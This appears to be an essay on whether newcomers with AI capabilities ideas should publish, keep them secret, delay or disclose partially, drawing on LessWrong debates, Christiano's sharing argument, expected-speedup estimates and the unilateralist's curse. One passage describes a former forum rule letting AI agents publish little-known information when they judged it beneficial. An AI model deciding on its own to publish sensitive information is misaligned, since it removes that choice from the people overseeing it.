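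The moderators tell newcomers not to be very afraid, since the bar may be lower than they think, but for posts about AI it is "pretty high". They look for good reasoning, new evidence or a new and interesting point, and for authors who build on earlier discussion. Muddled reasoning and ignorance of that discussion are standard reasons for rejecting a post.

In 2026, LessWrong also rewrote its rules on AI-written text. Anything that a language model wrote or substantially edited now has to go in a labelled block, even if a person revised it afterward. Light editing doesn't count, nor does using a model for research if the author writes the words. Software rejects posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. Newcomers can use the blocks, but a first post made up mostly of them will probably not get in. The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as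 testimony about what its author thinks, and an author who didn't write a sentence may not be able to defend it.

These rules most affect the people eggsyntax wrote for, whose chatbot often drafts the paper as well as praising it. They may also catch people who used no AI. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member called Richard reported that two commercial detectors had rated three of his own papers 55, 60 and 70 per cent likely to be AI-written, although he had not used AI to write or edit them. He thought the site risked rejecting good human writers for being too orderly. His evidence is thin, because he tested QuillBot and GPTZero, while LessWrong's moderators refer to Pangram. Moderators at the EA Forum (2026) found Pangram remarkably accurate in their own use, but they chose a milder policy. Since July their site has automatically labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely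 AI-written, and readers decide whether to read them.

Well-known authors seem to have an easier time. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, asked whether several of his popular posts would have needed the label, since AI had helped substantially with the writing. Moderators checked the posts and said they were fine. But the detector had given all of them a score of zero, and one moderator said that other people could also ask for a check before publishing. An unknown author who writes their own first post, keeps it short and leaves out the sensitive idea has a reasonable chance of getting in. The best available way for a newcomer to build a reputation is to start with such harmless work, for example by repeating a published experiment, and ask about the secret idea later. This is slow, and it doesn't help someone who has only one idea and doesn't want to become a researcher.

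### Hotlines and restricted posts

An EA Forum post on secrecy in biosecurity suggested something similar to the proposed MIRI form. Newcomers could text a trusted person, an "infohazard hotline", at any time to ask whether something was hazardous and where, if anywhere, they could discuss it. Those questions are easier to answer than whether an idea works, and newcomers wouldn't need a personal connection to ask them.

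The same post gives reasons a hotline might work badly. Senior biosecurity people disagree about what counts as an infohazard, so the advice would depend on who answered. Staff time was chronically scarce at Open Philanthropy, which the author thought effectively controlled entry to the field. Junior people already deferred to their seniors without understanding the reasons, and a hotline could make that worse if its staff gave verdicts without explanations. An AI hotline would get many more callers, and most would also want to know whether their ideas were right. It could only cope if staff declined to answer that question, or if they took only callers who had already run a test.

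LessWrong's earlier rules on AI writing included a small version of this for AI agents. An exception let an agent publish little-known information if it had thought the matter through and believed that publishing would substantially improve humanity's prospects. An agent unsure whether the information would help or harm was supposed to contact a moderator. LessWrong could easily invite humans to do the same, but staffing this might be very expensive.

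The other proposal is to restrict who can read a post. The person with the worrying paper wanted to share a draft with a few people, and somebody in that thread suggested an encrypted system for revealing ideas in part. The biosecurity post proposed a secure forum with controlled entry. A shared draft is the simplest option, and LessWrong's editor already supports it, but an author who opens a draft to anyone with the link can't control who forwards it. Encryption keeps out strangers but doesn't stop an approved reader from telling others. A secure forum would gather the most dangerous ideas in one place, where one careless or dishonest member could leak them all.

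Restricted posts would not end the gatekeeping either, because somebody has to choose the readers. Choosing them by karma, the points users get when others vote for their posts, would reward popularity, which is a poor guide to discretion. It would be fairer to let anyone submit an idea but only a few vetted people read it. Newcomers would then get a hearing without contacts, provided the readers had time to answer.

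## Whether to publish or stay silent

A newcomer may test an idea, ask about it in private and hear nothing useful back. They then have to decide alone whether to publish it.

### The case for silence

The strictest argument for silence is a LessWrong post from May 2024 that urged people to keep nearly all AI ideas private. Its author assumed that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, is much easier than building an aligned one. Many more people, with much more money, are also working on the easier task. Alignment researchers therefore have to finish before capabilities researchers do, so a publishable idea has to help alignment more than it helps capabilities. The author thought almost no research passed this test, not even work on making AI understandable or helpful, because a helpful AI will help anybody, including people racing to build more capable AI.

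The author also refused to excuse small harms. Arguing that an idea probably won't matter much shows only that the harm from publishing it is small. The author took the same view of drawing attention to ideas that are already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and of posts that label an idea as dangerous, since readers can learn from the label which ideas are powerful. The author suggested that people who found it hard to keep quiet stop thinking about AI and play a video game.

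The point about small harms is stronger than it sounds, because a thousand people can each correctly believe that their own post makes almost no difference, and together make a large one. But small benefits add up in the same way, and the author mostly assumed that these were rare. One commenter pointed out that anyone who tolerates no harm can't do anything. In the comments, the author made the milder claim that people weren't thinking hard enough before publishing, and listed topics that were probably good to publish, including decision theory and corrigibility (designing AI that lets people correct it).

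The test is also hard to apply. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capabilities work so that companies could limit the computing power they use for it. They decided that the boundaries were too fuzzy for any definition to match what really improves capabilities, and preferred to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little. A newcomer who is unsure about an insight could likewise treat it as capabilities work, though staying silent also has downsides.

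### What secrecy costs

One commenter replied that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that the best people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". The commenter also asked where the prohibition would stop, and whether Alan Turing should have kept quiet too. Even research on generating music, they argued, draws money into AI and raises demand for chips, though it won't end the world. leogao thought fear of saying things was already doing great harm to discussion of alignment, and that the harm was even greater when people became afraid to think about capabilities.

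Secrecy also protects bad ideas from criticism. In another thread, a programmer who works with language models guessed that a single breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI, and had a specific one in mind. They were confident enough in it that they would have spent about $20,000 of their own money on rented chips if they had wanted AGI to arrive. Since they didn't, they wrote down their predictions, stored them somewhere safe and mostly ignored the idea. Another user objected that people could refute the idea if the programmer explained it, but could do nothing with a scary idea that stayed hidden. This user also asked for a date by which the programmer would admit to being wrong. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who hints at a secret, because they can give a date without revealing the idea.

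A further objection is that silence may slow safety work more than it slows capabilities. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether its error falls. Alignment researchers have no such test for many of their problems, so they go astray more easily and need other people's criticism more. Another commenter roughly estimated that more than ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety. On that estimate, if every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was just as good at it, capabilities would advance less than 10 per cent faster. The commenter compared this with a case in which they all stopped publishing and safety research slowed by 50 per cent as a result.

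The 50 per cent is an assumption, and the 10 per cent comes from counting people, which works only if no single contribution matters much more than the rest. Somebody objected by citing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF came out of safety research and let OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a product that millions of people could use. The commenter who did the arithmetic doubted that RLHF had mattered so much, and thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by working on capabilities directly. Even so, another invention that important would make the head count unreliable.

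Most of these replies defend publishing safety research. They give a newcomer much less reason to publish an idea that would make training cheaper but has no use in safety. Even one of the post's most thorough critics asked anyone who had found and experimentally confirmed a low-cost trick for better training to reconsider publishing it.

### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, made a more careful argument for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was writing about ARC Evals, a team that tested what AI models could do and later became the independent organisation METR. He wanted it to share its tests, its results and its views on the strengths and weaknesses of language model agents like the one Ozyrus had proposed. He would include details of an agent's design when the results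 were hard to report without them, even if the design was slightly better than the best public ones.

His main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company may protect a model poorly because it doesn't realise how much damage a thief could do with it, and governments tend to react to abilities they can see. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. The people pushing AI forward already know what their models can do, so publication mostly informs everybody else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster AI progress.

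He also thought the harm was smaller than it seemed. If companies make easy improvements to agents now, those improvements won't be available later, when investment rises. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day this way would slow it by half a day later. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves and politicians are paying attention. On those figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. But he thought the later slowdown could be anywhere from nothing to 0.9 of a day, so the net effect could easily be good or bad.

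This argument supports publishing some of what newcomers find. Someone who discovers that an existing model can do something alarming has a good reason to tell people. The case for publishing a new training method is much weaker, since describing it teaches the public little about what today's models can do. Christiano himself strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately improving agents as a way to make AI safer.

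### Would somebody else publish it anyway?

He doubted that such ideas depend on any one person. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people had independently thought of asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. If an idea is about to appear elsewhere, the counterfactual acceleration from publishing it (how much sooner the capability arrives because of that disclosure) is only a few weeks.

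An alignment researcher on LessWrong argued that if capabilities researchers will probably publish an idea before AGI arrives, its discoverer can work on something else and wait for them, even if the idea has some value for safety. People often treat the same likelihood as permission to publish. Waiting also turns out well if the idea is wrong. The argument is sensible for someone with other useful work to do, but it is weaker if the safety value is large and time is short.

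Publishing an idea can also do harm even if somebody at an AI company has already thought of it, because companies can pursue only a few ideas at once. Another LessWrong user noted that the core ideas behind o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, were circulating in 2022, but OpenAI took about two years to release the model. On this view, public discussion matters because it reminds the people who choose what to build about neglected ideas. A post by someone they don't know rarely has that effect, though a popular post might.

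### How much faster could one post make things?

The stakes are easier to judge with numbers, even invented ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, so developers needed about a sixth as much computing power to reach the same result a year later. At that rate, a hypothetical 10 per cent gain in efficiency is worth ln 1.1 ÷ ln 6 of a year, or about 19 days of progress.

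Most ideas never produce their hoped-for gain, though. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the idea is new, a 10 per cent chance that it then works at the scale companies care about, and a 20 per cent chance that a post would get it adopted. The expected acceleration is 19.4 days × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20, or about 11 minutes.

Even eleven minutes would matter if AGI is as dangerous as many people on the forums believe. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowered the chance that AGI kills everyone by one percentage point. Eleven minutes would then be worth about 1,700 lives on average, in a world of eight billion people. The May 2024 post's author could fairly cite this estimate. But benefits count on the same scale, so a post that also saved alignment researchers a similarly tiny amount of time would cancel out its harm.

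A small chance of a very large effect can change the result. If the same post also has a one-in-100,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, that adds about 26 minutes to the expected speedup, more than twice as much as all the ordinary possibilities together. A one-in-a-million chance would add less than three minutes. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for their own idea, so the most useful question is whether the idea could have such a large effect at all. A slightly better learning rate could not, but a design for a new sort of AI might, although its author is still probably wrong.

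A small experiment won't always settle this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements barely help small models, or even harm them, but help more as training grows. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a huge one four times as efficient. At Ho and colleagues' rate of progress, a fourfold gain would take more than nine months. A completely new approach may look even worse at first. The alignment researcher who favoured waiting compared it to an early rocket in a world of good aeroplanes, where the rocket can't fly until somebody invents the fuel.

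### The unilateralist's curse

Other people may have the same idea as the newcomer. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases where any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each misjudges the step's value by some random amount. If the step is harmful and each member independently has a probability p of thinking it good, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance rises with the size of the group because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

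One of their historical examples resembles the newcomer's situation. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and so might make a bomb possible. He decided to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out, he began to fear a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

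Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. In one version of their model, the action's value and people's errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone should then act if their estimate of the value is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Nobody can do this calculation for a real idea, so they also suggest imagining a vote among everyone able to act, and going ahead only if most would agree. This suits secret ideas because the voters don't have to meet or share any information.

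Suppose 30 people hold an idea and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 per cent. If one of them is certain to stay silent, the chance falls only to about 77 per cent. One commenter imagined thirty people in the 1980s all keeping quiet about a terrible weapon. At these odds, all thirty would stay silent about one time in five.

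But if a person about to publish stays silent instead, the idea still has a 77 per cent chance of coming out. Their silence therefore prevents publication 23 per cent of the time, and may delay it in other cases. A shared custom of restraint does far more. If all 30 people cut their chance of publishing from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the idea has only a 26 per cent chance of coming out.

If only one person has an idea, there is no unilateralist's curse, and silence is completely effective. As more people have the same idea, the curse gets stronger but each person's silence matters less, and with hundreds of people it hardly matters. A newcomer rarely knows how many others have the idea. Searching for earlier work helps a little, and if the idea follows easily from a well-known recent paper, the group is probably large.

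Caution can go too far. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice, since much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up on LessWrong. But they add that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that scientists once deferred to authority too much but now win prizes for being first. Their response probably applies to AI, where a good capabilities idea can bring its author a job and a lot of money. The curse makes publication too common only when the idea is harmful, so it is no reason to withhold something that most informed people would want published.

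### What changes when AI does the research

AI now does part of the work of inventing and testing ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (November 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) argues that AI accounted for less than half, because the company would also have bought more computing power to test the extra ideas.

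Faster research makes silence less valuable because someone, or some AI, will probably find the idea sooner anyway. But it also makes silence more valuable, because newcomers can no longer count on their best protection, which was that nobody important would read their posts. In an earlier discussion, a LessWrong user asked whether people were sure that nobody would feed their speculations to a 2027 model and tell it to find overlooked capabilities ideas. Companies can already have AI agents read forum posts in bulk and try out whatever looks promising.

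To see how these effects might combine, suppose AI readers raise the chance of adoption from 20 to 60 per cent, but AI researchers have already found so much that the chance of the idea being new falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent. Suppose progress is also twice as fast, so that a 10 per cent gain is worth about 10 days instead of 19. The expected acceleration then falls from the 11 minutes calculated earlier to about 4. If the chance of novelty stayed at 2 per cent, it would rise to about 17 minutes, so even the direction of the change depends on guesses.

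leogao already thought untested ideas were worth little. They will be worth even less if AI produces far more of them than a company has the computing power to test. A convincing test result would be worth more.

Algorithms seem to matter more than many people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which is fewer than outsiders had assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user worried that this could undermine proposed treaties that would make algorithmic advances public and rely on inspectors to watch large computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs less computing power than expected,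 a published trick might help someone with a cluster that nobody is watching. A commenter replied that the most capable models may still need more than 10^26 operations. Even so, ideas that reduce the computing power needed for training now deserve more caution than most.

### Delay, or publish only part

The simplest alternative to publishing everything or staying silent forever is to wait until a fixed date, perhaps six months away, then search again and decide. If somebody else has published the idea by then, the newcomer can discuss its safety implications without revealing anything. If nobody has, the newcomer may know more about whether it works. A commenter on a proposed secrecy rule suggested that someone who is told a dangerous idea owes silence only for as long as they would likely have taken to find it themselves, such as a week for an idea they would have found a week later. Newcomers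 could apply this to their own ideas by guessing how long the next person would take to find them.

Christiano's argument gives a reason not to wait too long. If days become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, a speed-up just before AGI does more harm than the same speed-up today. Delay makes most sense for an idea that may be harmless or may soon appear elsewhere, and least sense for one that its author definitely intends to publish eventually.

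Another option is to publish a result without the method. ARC Evals did this in August 2023, when it described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. OpenAI did something similar in November 2026 by publishing its record of pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting text before later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

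Withholding details also makes a claim harder to check. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the company's research speed, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers who know METR's work still have some reason to trust its conclusions. They have no such reason to trust a newcomer who posts "my method cuts training by 30 per cent" without the method. If people do believe the claim, they learn that the gain exists and is worth looking for.

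Publishing only the safety implication is usually better. Anthropic's disclosure about computing power is a good example. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that rules covering only models above 10^26 operations could miss some capable ones. Anthropic wanted the threshold lowered to 10^25. Regulators could act on that warning without learning how the company trains its models with so little computing power. A newcomer could likewise write that a certain safety test would miss models trained on their own recent history, and leave out the training method. If the warning makes no sense without the method, the newcomer has to choose between silence and full publication.
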